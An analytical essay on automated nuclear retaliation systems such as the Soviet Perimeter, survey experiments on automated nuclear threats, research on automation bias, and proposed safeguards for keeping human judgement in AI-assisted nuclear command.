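A dead hand is a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Its supporters can argue that an enemy who expects automatic retaliation will not attack, so the system will never have to launch anything. They can make this argument without showing that a machine judges warnings better than an officer.

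Supporters make two claims. The first is that automatic retaliation deters a surprise attack meant to kill everyone who could order retaliation before they can do so. Suppose, for illustration, that such an attack has a 30% chance of preventing all retaliation. An automatic system that works 90% of the time would cut that chance to 3%. But a 70% chance of being destroyed should already deter almost any government, so the system matters most against an enemy that thinks nuclear war is coming anyway and wants to strike first.

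The second claim comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately raises a shared risk of war until the other side gives way. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall Schelling's example of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might slip. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, a driver can make a threat credible by throwing away the steering wheel. A computer that launches by itself would make a nuclear threat credible in the same way, because it would launch even though doing so is suicidal.

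Let $q$ be the chance of nuclear war if the threatened state resists, $D$ the harm that war would do to it, and $G$ the value of what it would give up by yielding. It should yield if

$$qD > G.$$

If war would be 1,000 times as bad for the threatened state as yielding, any chance of war above 1 in 1,000 is enough to make yielding the better choice. The threat therefore doesn't need to be very believable, but the state making it runs the same risk of war.

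The two claims require different machines. A machine that guards against surprise attack can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded on its owner's territory. A machine for brinkmanship launches when the enemy does something its owner has forbidden, such as using ordinary aircraft to defend an ally. The Soviet Union built something close to the first kind.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system is called Perimeter. The usual account of its procedure, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats, goes like this:

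1. Someone in authority turned the system on, presumably during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, such as radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure.
3. If they found an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a link to the war room of the General Staff, the top of the Soviet armed forces. If the link worked and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system assumed that someone there could still order retaliation, and shut down.
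4. If the link was dead, the system passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The people in the bunker could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters and sent launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they flew over them.

*Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test of the system on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the unlock codes that lower-ranking officers needed to launch anything. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes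 apart, and at first the test seemed unremarkable.

In these accounts, people still carried out the last step, but it is unclear how much they had to decide. Blair writes that a small team only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated", with no role for the nuclear missile crews. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says three officers were on duty in the bunker. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the officers were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply. He says some people think the officers would have deliberated, while others think they would have obeyed without hesitation.

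If the officers were free to refuse, Perimeter had a human in the loop. But that freedom also made retaliation less certain, which weakens the first claim. An officer who knows his country has already lost the war might see no point in killing millions more. A state that wants retaliation to be certain has to remove that choice, which also removes the last person who could notice a mistake.

Sources also disagree about whether Perimeter ever went out of service. Beudot says it became operational in 1985, and Blair wrote in 1993 that it still existed and that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. According to il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”*, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed its existence in 2011. In September 2026, three news organisations reported on a command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. One of them, the Danish outlet Danwatch, had found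 procurement records from 2018 to 2024 for more than 600 km of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* relays Danwatch's conclusion that Russia had reactivated a system that analysts had long thought dormant.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rejects this conclusion in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026). He accepts that Russia has completed a significant upgrade of the bunker, but argues that the system cannot have been reactivated because it was never permanently switched off. He sees no sign that Russia has changed how its nuclear command works. His reading is more convincing, because construction reveals very little about who or what can order a launch. An article in War on the Rocks mentions media claims that Perimeter now uses AI, but there seems to be no public evidence for them.

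### A reason to wait

Perimeter may have made nuclear war less likely. A leader under pressure to launch on warning could turn the system on and wait instead. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions, so Perimeter would not launch. Hoffman says the Soviet Union built it to relieve this pressure on its ageing leaders, not to deter the United States.

Podvig's description fits this account. He writes that since the early 1970s the Soviet Union had mainly planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. He also writes that once the early-warning system detected an attack, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command". That command probably turned Perimeter on.

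The effect can be large if leaders trust the system. If a dead hand reduced the harm of waiting from 10% to 1% of the harm of a mistaken war, the certainty needed to launch in the earlier launch-on-warning calculation would rise from 91% to 99%. But nobody knows whether any Soviet leader would have waited because of Perimeter. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book about AI, instead presents Perimeter as a troubling example of the appeal of automation, because the Soviet Union deployed it within two years of Petrov's false alarm.

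Russia may also have reasons for such a system that the United States lacks. In introducing an interview with two former American officials, ChinaTalk claimed that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. One likely reason is that Russia relies more on land-based missiles and less on submarines at sea. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) likewise expect automation to be more attractive to states that doubt their ability to launch a second strike or fear a coup (*A Stable Nuclear Future?*). Marina Yesina (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks the bunker work reflects Russian concern about growing American capabilities. She also quotes a Norwegian military lecturer who mentions American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

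The United States dealt with the same problem by trusting people. Blair explains that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checked for almost the same conditions. Under the American arrangement, however, a rogue or mistaken commander could have misused the authority. Russia's situation is therefore a good reason for a command system that survives an attack, which Podvig considers a normal part of having nuclear forces. It is a much weaker reason to let sensors determine when launch authority is transferred. The case is weaker still for the United States, although Lowther and McGiffin repeated their call for an American system in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks.

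### Automated threats in three experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz used three survey experiments in the United Kingdom to test the second claim, that giving up control makes a threat more believable. They released the results in 2025 and published them in January 2026. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

All three experiments used the same story. It is 2030, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch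 automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed his order, and the second adds that the automated system is on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about 400 for each version. One group was told outright that a computer would make the final decision, and the other that Putin would. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording might exaggerate the difference, so they removed it for the second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. The third, in October 2024, used the second experiment's wording with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Each MP read both versions, in random order, because the sample was too small to divide.

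The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one Putin controlled, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) and the 2025 paper.

| Outcome | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia launches if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to NATO using missiles or aircraft | higher | higher, not significant | 9 points higher |
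| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated.

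The results are inconsistent. In the second experiment, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly more willing to give in to it. The MPs were more willing to give in, even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters because the automated threat was unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but Schwartz and Horowitz thought of them after seeing the results.

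The effect on MPs is also small. A change of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is a net shift of about ten people, and the average moved by only 0.18 on the full seven-point scale. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz called the changes "meaningful but modest", which seems right.

Some of the effect may not come from automation. In the automated version, Putin makes an extra announcement and has a working system in place, so he has visibly done more to prepare for a launch. A fairer comparison might have him take an equally concrete step in the non-automated version, such as moving warheads to their launchers.

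Threats can also backfire. In the first experiment, all participants began by reading a vaguer warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Compared with this warning, the explicit nuclear threats made people see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that automation would strengthen these reactions, but they found no significant difference between the automated and non-automated threats. They think opinions about Russia were already so negative that they had little room to get worse. A leader who has decided to make a nuclear threat might therefore face little extra political backlash for automating it.

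Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", because automation could make nuclear use more likely and raises serious ethical questions. They want states to protect their second-strike capability, negotiate a ban on automated launch, and threaten sanctions against anyone building such a system. They also want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat.

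A threat that works better can still be a terrible idea. In an example with invented numbers, a leader is bluffing and would never launch. His enemy backs down 60% of the time, and he loses the dispute the other 40%. If automation makes the enemy back down 69% of the time, the leader wins more often, but in the remaining 31% of cases the machine starts a nuclear war he did not want.

### Secrecy and mistakes

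A dead hand cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, a point made in the film Dr. Strangelove. The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, so it probably did little to deter Washington in its early years. This counts against the first claim but not against Hoffman's account, because a secret system can still reassure the leaders who own it.

Enemies may not believe a state that announces such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would be unlikely to share its source code, which might reveal a weakness, and that leaders are known to dislike giving up control. States would also have a reason to bluff. The experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was real. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a modest chance that the system is real could make an enemy hesitate. That is consistent with Schelling's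 argument, but it also means that a state could get some of the benefit by pretending to have the system, without the risk of a real one.

A reminder can also provoke the other side. In August 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev warned Donald Trump online about the dangers of the "Dead Hand". Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to what he called appropriate areas in response. This was more an exchange of insults than a serious crisis, so it is weak evidence about how a real automated threat would work.

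The most serious objection is that nobody can take back a mistaken launch. Perimeter was safer than launch on warning in one respect, because it waited for explosions, and none of the well-known false alarms of the Cold War involved one. A mistaken launch also required several things to go wrong together, though they might not be independent. A major earthquake can shake seismic sensors and cut communications at the same time, which is presumably one reason for having other kinds of sensor. A real nuclear explosion could also lead to a mistaken launch. It might be an accident with one of the country's own warheads, which radiation and pressure sensors couldn't distinguish from an enemy bomb, or a single strike after which the surviving leaders wanted to negotiate but had lost contact with the bunker.

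For the first claim to justify a dead hand, the system has to prevent more wars than it starts. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 100 in a million per year and a dead hand halves it. If the two kinds of war are equally bad, the system is worth having only if its chance of launching wrongly is below 50 in a million per year. The historical record is far too short for anyone to estimate either chance. Turning the system on only in a crisis would reduce the risk of a mistake, but a crisis is also when communications are most likely to fail and sensors are most likely to give confusing readings.

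The danger is greater if two countries have dead-hand systems. If one launches by mistake, its missiles cause explosions and cut communications in the other country, which are the conditions that trigger the second system. Neither government could stop the exchange by explaining the error. Brinkmanship has a similar problem. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver sees it in time and can still steer.

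This could happen between existing nuclear states. North Korea's nuclear law already threatens automatic retaliation, and Political Bytes (2026) claims that a constitutional amendment in March requires it if a foreign power kills Kim Jong Un. That claim needs caution because the text the source quotes comes from the nuclear law, not the constitution.

### If AI could find the hidden missiles

Better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers could make automation more tempting. An attacker has to find them and then follow them until a weapon arrives. Horowitz and colleagues explain that machine learning could help by sorting through large amounts of sensor data. A government that feared losing its missiles would want to fire them sooner, perhaps too soon for people to make the decision. Shanahan warns that combining such tracking with automated launch would give states even more reason to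 strike first in a crisis.

In wargames run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, players who feared a total breakdown of nuclear command often wanted to automate their launches completely, according to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a 2023 Atlantic article reprinted by Reader Supported News. The games were short and stressful, and the players didn't have to explain how such a system would work. They might have been more careful with months to think.

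A system like Perimeter would not solve the problem that tracking creates. It ensures that a launch order goes out after an attack, but it can't launch missiles that the attack has destroyed. A state whose missiles can be tracked and destroyed would need a machine that launches before the enemy's warheads land. Such a machine would have to act on warnings alone, so it would lack Perimeter's main protection against false alarms.

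*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, makes a strong case for doubting that AI could find all of these weapons. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time in a vast and noisy ocean. Mobile launchers can hide in tunnels, move at night and use decoys, and the defender can attack the satellites that look for them. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so it would be risking its own survival on an untested plan.

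An attacker that can probably destroy any one submarine or missile launcher may still fail to destroy them all. If a country has eight submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all eight is only 43%. Against 100 mobile launchers, even an independent 99% chance for each gives only a 37% chance of destroying them all. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads.

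The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, because one new sensor might reveal every submarine of the same type. Small forces are also more exposed. Britain normally keeps only one armed submarine on patrol, the part of its force that is hardest to destroy, and an attacker that could find submarines 90% of the time would have a 90% chance of finding it. Missile defences could also help the attacker by stopping some of the surviving missiles, although decoys are cheaper than interceptors.

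Reliably tracking all of a large nuclear force therefore looks unlikely in the near future. But a government can become frightened well before the technology works. Shanahan notes that merely believing a rival is reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions could be destabilising. Rumours about a rival's submarine tracking could have a similar effect. Decoys, tunnels and more submarines on patrol would help a frightened government more than a dead hand would, because they protect its missiles and can't launch them by mistake.

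## Whether a human check works, and what would make it work

A government can follow a rule requiring human approval while a machine in effect makes its decisions, if the officer responsible approves whatever the screen shows. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and Saltini and Pan have the same worry about promises of human control in nuclear command. A researcher at Georgetown University's CSET who operated the Aegis missile-defence system at 26 told the Nobel laureates' assembly in July 2026 that a state that won't pay to prepare its people "has already delegated the decision to the machine", whatever its written policy.

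This is probably the most damaging objection to a default of human oversight, because the people who make it mostly agree that humans should be in control, but they doubt that a rule can achieve it. How serious it is depends on how often people defer to machines and whether anything can make them defer less.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an officer reports a false alarm as an attack. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a radar filter deletes a real missile and nobody checks what it deleted. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

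Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification system failed, in an organisation used to relying on the automated settings. Three people died. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to trust their machines less might have prevented the 2003 accidents, but it would not have stopped the Vincennes from shooting down the airliner.

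A state with secure submarines can tolerate officers who lean towards distrusting the warning software, as Petrov did. But distrust is dangerous in early warning too, because an officer who has learned to disregard the software will also ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and used features such as the wings and tail to judge whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm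 or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI might make officers more likely to defer to AI. However, changing an answer was often correct, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

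Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes directly in May 2025, when they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger, counting only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. The AI was wrong in only about half of these rounds, so the rates when it was wrong are roughly twice as high. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues put those rates at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the survey group.

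Even these figures understate deference, because someone whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the same wrong answer. Suppose that first answers were as accurate as answers in the practice rounds, which were 77% correct for cadets and 52% for the public. Then, when the AI contradicted a right answer, cadets abandoned it about 11% of the time and the public about 35%. (This is only a rough estimate, since the practice rounds had no time limit.)

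It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from West Point's training, and Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved that any of it does. The cadets were better at the task, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were relying on a label that had no bearing on accuracy. They had no way of knowing this, and an officer who hears from a contractor that its software has been thoroughly tested may be in the same position.

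Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because they seem to have counted every round in which the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, including rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed. The total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what we would expect if the researchers counted all the easy rounds with AI advice.

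*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, gives better evidence of distrust. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments. They showed algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. These results are encouraging for nuclear decisions, where the potential damage is greatest, but Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

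In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI with different combinations of features for use in strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). They trusted it more if it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. He thinks this contradicts the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The survey does show that officers have sensible opinions about AI, but they may act differently when facing a real alarm in the middle of the night.

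So the experiments don't support the idea that soldiers approve everything a machine suggests, but they differ from nuclear warning in ways that probably make deference look rarer than it would be there. In the aircraft tests, people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an early-warning officer usually sees the machine's conclusion first. The AI was also wrong half the time, while good warning software would classify nearly every event correctly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The aircraft tests also could not measure errors of omission.

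Operators can also defer to a machine because of their orders. Early press reports claimed that Israeli officers took only seconds to approve targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the approvals reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, more sceptical operators would not have changed much, because deference was already part of the army's rules.

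### How deference weakens a check

Suppose an officer catches a share $c$ of false alarms when she examines them herself, but accepts the machine's answer without examining it a share $d$ of the time. The share of false alarms that get past her is

$$d + (1-d)(1-c).$$

If she examines every alarm and catches 90% of the false ones, 10% get through. If she defers to the machine 80% of the time, she accepts 80% of the false alarms without checking them and misses a tenth of the remaining 20%, so 82% get through. The table also includes the rough estimates of deference from the aircraft tests.

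| How often she defers | Gets through if she catches 90% of those she examines | Gets through if she catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1% |
| 11% (cadets) | 20% | 12% |
| 35% (public) | 42% | 36% |
| 80% | 82% | 80% |

If the officer accepts 80% of false alarms without examining them, making her ten times less likely to miss the ones she does examine would only cut the share that gets through from 82% to about 80%. Halving the share she accepts unexamined, to 40%, would cut it to 46%. A state that wants a working human check should therefore put most of its effort into getting people to examine alarms, and less into making them better at it.

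Adding a second officer helps less than it seems to. Two officers who examine everything independently would let through 1% of false alarms. If each deferred to the machine 80% of the time, independently of the other, they would let through 67%. If the second officer just trusted the first, the share would stay at 82%, as with one officer.

### Errors that start outside the nuclear system

People can't scrutinise a machine's work if they don't know that a machine did it. Shanahan is particularly worried about AI in intelligence, conventional weapons and office software, where it can shape what nuclear decision-makers believe without their knowledge. He expects errors to pass from one system to the next and grow on the way. For example:

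1. During a crisis, an analyst asks a language model to summarise some intercepted messages, and the model mistakes an exercise order for a real one.
2. Software in another office reads the summary and raises its estimate of the enemy's readiness.
3. A planner who knows about neither program cites the summary and the estimate in a briefing.
4. The head of government reads that separate sources agree.

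The apparent agreement can do more harm than the original error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the enemy is preparing to attack, and a report of this sort is five times as likely to appear when the enemy is preparing as when it isn't. One report raises the chance to about 5%, and three independent reports raise it to about 56%. If all three repeat one mistaken summary, the leader should still put the chance at about 5%, but she can't tell from the briefing that the reports share a source.

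AI also tends to reduce the number of people who might notice that something is wrong. Kahn and colleagues report that, with an AI system called Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps found targets about as well as a unit of more than 2,000 did in the Iraq war. Such systems increase the scale and speed of targeting, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), and this presumably leaves less attention for each target. An enemy can exploit this lack of attention. Shanahan mentions faked recordings of leaders and false information tailored to mislead military staff. He also worries about AI agents, which carry out tasks across computer networks by themselves and may behave unpredictably.

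A country can mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear threat even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a scenario in which an AI has authority to attack satellites in a conventional war. If the enemy also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Kimball has a similar concern about the Pentagon's plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, because a cyberattack aimed at the conventional side could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear side.

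A rule about who authorises a launch addresses none of this, but extending the default to every chatbot in a defence ministry would be unworkable. Most of the proposed safeguards therefore apply at particular points leading up to a nuclear decision.

### Keeping AI away from launches and targets

Kimball wants to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from the authority to launch, so that neither a software error nor a hacker who had taken over the software could launch anything directly. This would require little change in a state whose launch orders already pass through a human chain. Lowther and McGiffin are the obvious opponents, because their automated response couldn't work without the connection.

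But a gap between two computers gives little protection if the person who relays the message between them accepts the first computer's output without question. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid a machine that can only veto a launch. Kimball might accept an exception for such a machine, since he proposes automated "tripwires" that would prevent escalation without human approval.

He also opposes using AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or for "adaptive targeting", the choice of new targets after a nuclear war has begun. He fears that a president with very little time would pick from options generated by an algorithm.

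*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes real-time target selection as much riskier than selection in advance, which people have time to review. This distinction seems right. Planners can spend months checking a peacetime list, and a ban on using software here could rule out a plan that would kill fewer civilians. In a nuclear war they would have damaged sensors and no time to check, so the case for banning real-time selection by software is much stronger. Either ban would be hard to define, because software that only finds missile launchers in satellite images still largely determines which targets planners can select.

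### Saying where an assessment came from

Shanahan thinks American leaders should at least require explicit disclosure whenever someone has used generative AI in an assessment that helps develop nuclear options. Leaders would then know when AI had contributed to an assessment. Disclosure would add only a few lines to each report, and hardly anyone seems to object to it in principle.

If nearly every report carries the same notice that AI was used, readers will soon stop seeing it. An analyst may also not know that a report she relies on came partly from a language model. Disclosure would work better if it showed which claims came from AI, what evidence they rest on and whether a person had checked that evidence. Recording this takes much more work, but officials had to reconstruct roughly the same information in a hurry when they stopped the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship. The West Point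 results suggest that a notice should also give the software's measured error rate, since people will trust a phrase like "extensively tested" whether or not it means anything.

### Sensors and analysts that can disagree

Disclosure doesn't help if every source contains the same error. The false alarm of November 1979 came from a training tape. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have treated the alarm as real, because a realistic tape contains just what the sensors would report in an actual attack. It adds that recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond the sensor data.

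This is true only when people have no connection to the satellites and radars except through the AI. The officers in 1979 checked them directly. A state therefore needs a way to reach the original readings without going through the software that raised the alarm. It also needs some analysts to record their own opinion before they see the machine's, as the people in the aircraft tests had to.

This is expensive, because the state has to pay for a second team and sometimes for older equipment it would like to retire. It also conflicts with the Pentagon's effort to buy software that merges all the feeds into one picture. The people responsible for that software could reasonably say that a single picture is quicker to read and that two conflicting ones would confuse a president with minutes to decide. A compromise would be to give leaders the merged picture while a separate team, with authority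 to cancel the alarm, checks the original data.

The CSET researcher suggests using AI to generate disagreement. One fluent model with an objective tone could skew a discussion among officers, but ten or more, each producing plausible scenarios that challenge the officers' assumptions, might improve it. This would be cheaper than hiring ten more analysts. However, models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots. Nobody can read ten scenarios during a missile attack either, so the idea is better suited to a crisis that lasts days.

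### Practising false alarms

A warning officer may serve for years without seeing a serious false alarm, and so have good reason to trust the system. Exercises can supply the missing experience. They should include convincing false alarms, but also enough simulated attacks that officers don't learn to dismiss every warning.

Exercises would also show how often officers defer to the machine. If instructors planted 50 false alarms in a year and the officers accepted 5, the estimated failure rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Saltini and Pan's method for calculating the risk of an accidental launch requires this kind of number. An estimate from exercises is much better than a guess, though the rate would probably be different when officers were really afraid.

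The CSET researcher lists many requirements for human control, including training, certification, regular exercises, engineers who work alongside military units, and oversight that matches the gravity of the decision. All of this takes staff and time away from other duties. Exercises could also conceivably help to start a nuclear war, since test data probably caused the false alarm of 1979. They should therefore run on equipment with no connection to the live warning system, even though this makes them less realistic.

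Kahn would rely on training, testing and military doctrine instead of a requirement for human control. She points out that armed forces have not usually required such control when they delegated tasks to machines, and that they can shape how their people use a system far more than a company can with its customers. This is a reasonable position for most weapons. In nuclear command, it would be odd to choose between training and the requirement, because training makes a required approval more useful, and without the requirement a hurried government could remove the trained person altogether.

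### Independent reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions and that engineers can test a technology adequately, but AI may undermine all three assumptions.

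Such a review is the best way to address the indirect route, because it can follow a claim across offices that know nothing about each other's software. The studies Shanahan wants would do much the same. Reviewers could plant a harmless false report in an intelligence database during an exercise and see whether it reaches the head of government's briefing.

The reviewers would need to know about both nuclear operations and advanced AI, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative admits that few people do. They would also need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and the organisations that run those systems are likely to resist giving it. A review every five years would reveal little about a model that its supplier updates every few months, so each major update should trigger a smaller review, as the Pentagon's directive already requires for substantial changes to autonomous weapons.

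### Talks among the nuclear states

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Kimball proposes a standing group of government experts to which nuclear-armed states would regularly report how they use AI in nuclear command and limit the risks. Shanahan would start with any available channel, including informal meetings of experts.

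*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that states should not rely on agreements to forgo AI, because a determined state could easily disguise its code from inspectors. This is a strong objection to a treaty limiting the use of AI to track a rival's submarines, since each side would gain by cheating.

Verification matters much less for most of the safeguards above. A state that runs false-alarm drills or keeps an independent radar team is safer whether or not its rival does the same, so it has little reason to cheat and no need to verify anything before it starts. Talks could still help by spreading good methods and by reassuring each government that the other isn't about to hand its decisions to a machine. They could also lead to changes in alert posture that would improve every human check by giving people more time to do it.

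### What heavy restrictions could cost

Critics of these safeguards can reply that people cause errors too. Kahn's best example is the F/A-18 fighter. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the pilot must keep her hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and her corrections would make a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, she must stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. Kahn also thinks that military decisions today are often poor, made by tired people with little information. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, and that AI might learn to recognise such failures.

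The catapult is a good argument against an absolute ban on autonomy, but a default against autonomy could easily allow an exception for it. The Navy knows from a great many launches that the computer does better than the pilot, while nobody has comparable evidence about nuclear warnings. Most of the benefits that Agahi describes also come from software that advises people, which the default allows as long as they can examine the advice.

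Better software may still involve a trade-off, because it may also encourage deference. Suppose the present system raises ten false alarms and an officer who examines all of them lets one through. New software removes nine of the ten, but the officer now defers to it 80% of the time. On average, 0.82 false alarms get through, so the state is slightly safer even though the officer checks far fewer alarms. If the software removes only five of the ten, about four get through, compared with one under the present system.

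With 80% deference, the software has to remove at least 88% of the false alarms to break even. If exercises and independent analysts kept deference down to the cadets' 11%, it would have to remove only about half. So the safeguards that make officers examine alarms complement AI in early warning, because they make its use much easier to justify.

### Using AI to strengthen oversight

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by Herbert Lin, also proposes using AI to improve human control. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program decides who may work with nuclear weapons and their command systems. It evaluates people continuously and can disqualify them for reasons that include crime, drug or alcohol problems, mental disorders, money troubles and security violations. Lin suggests that AI could sort through the large amount of information this requires and flag concerns for people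 to review.

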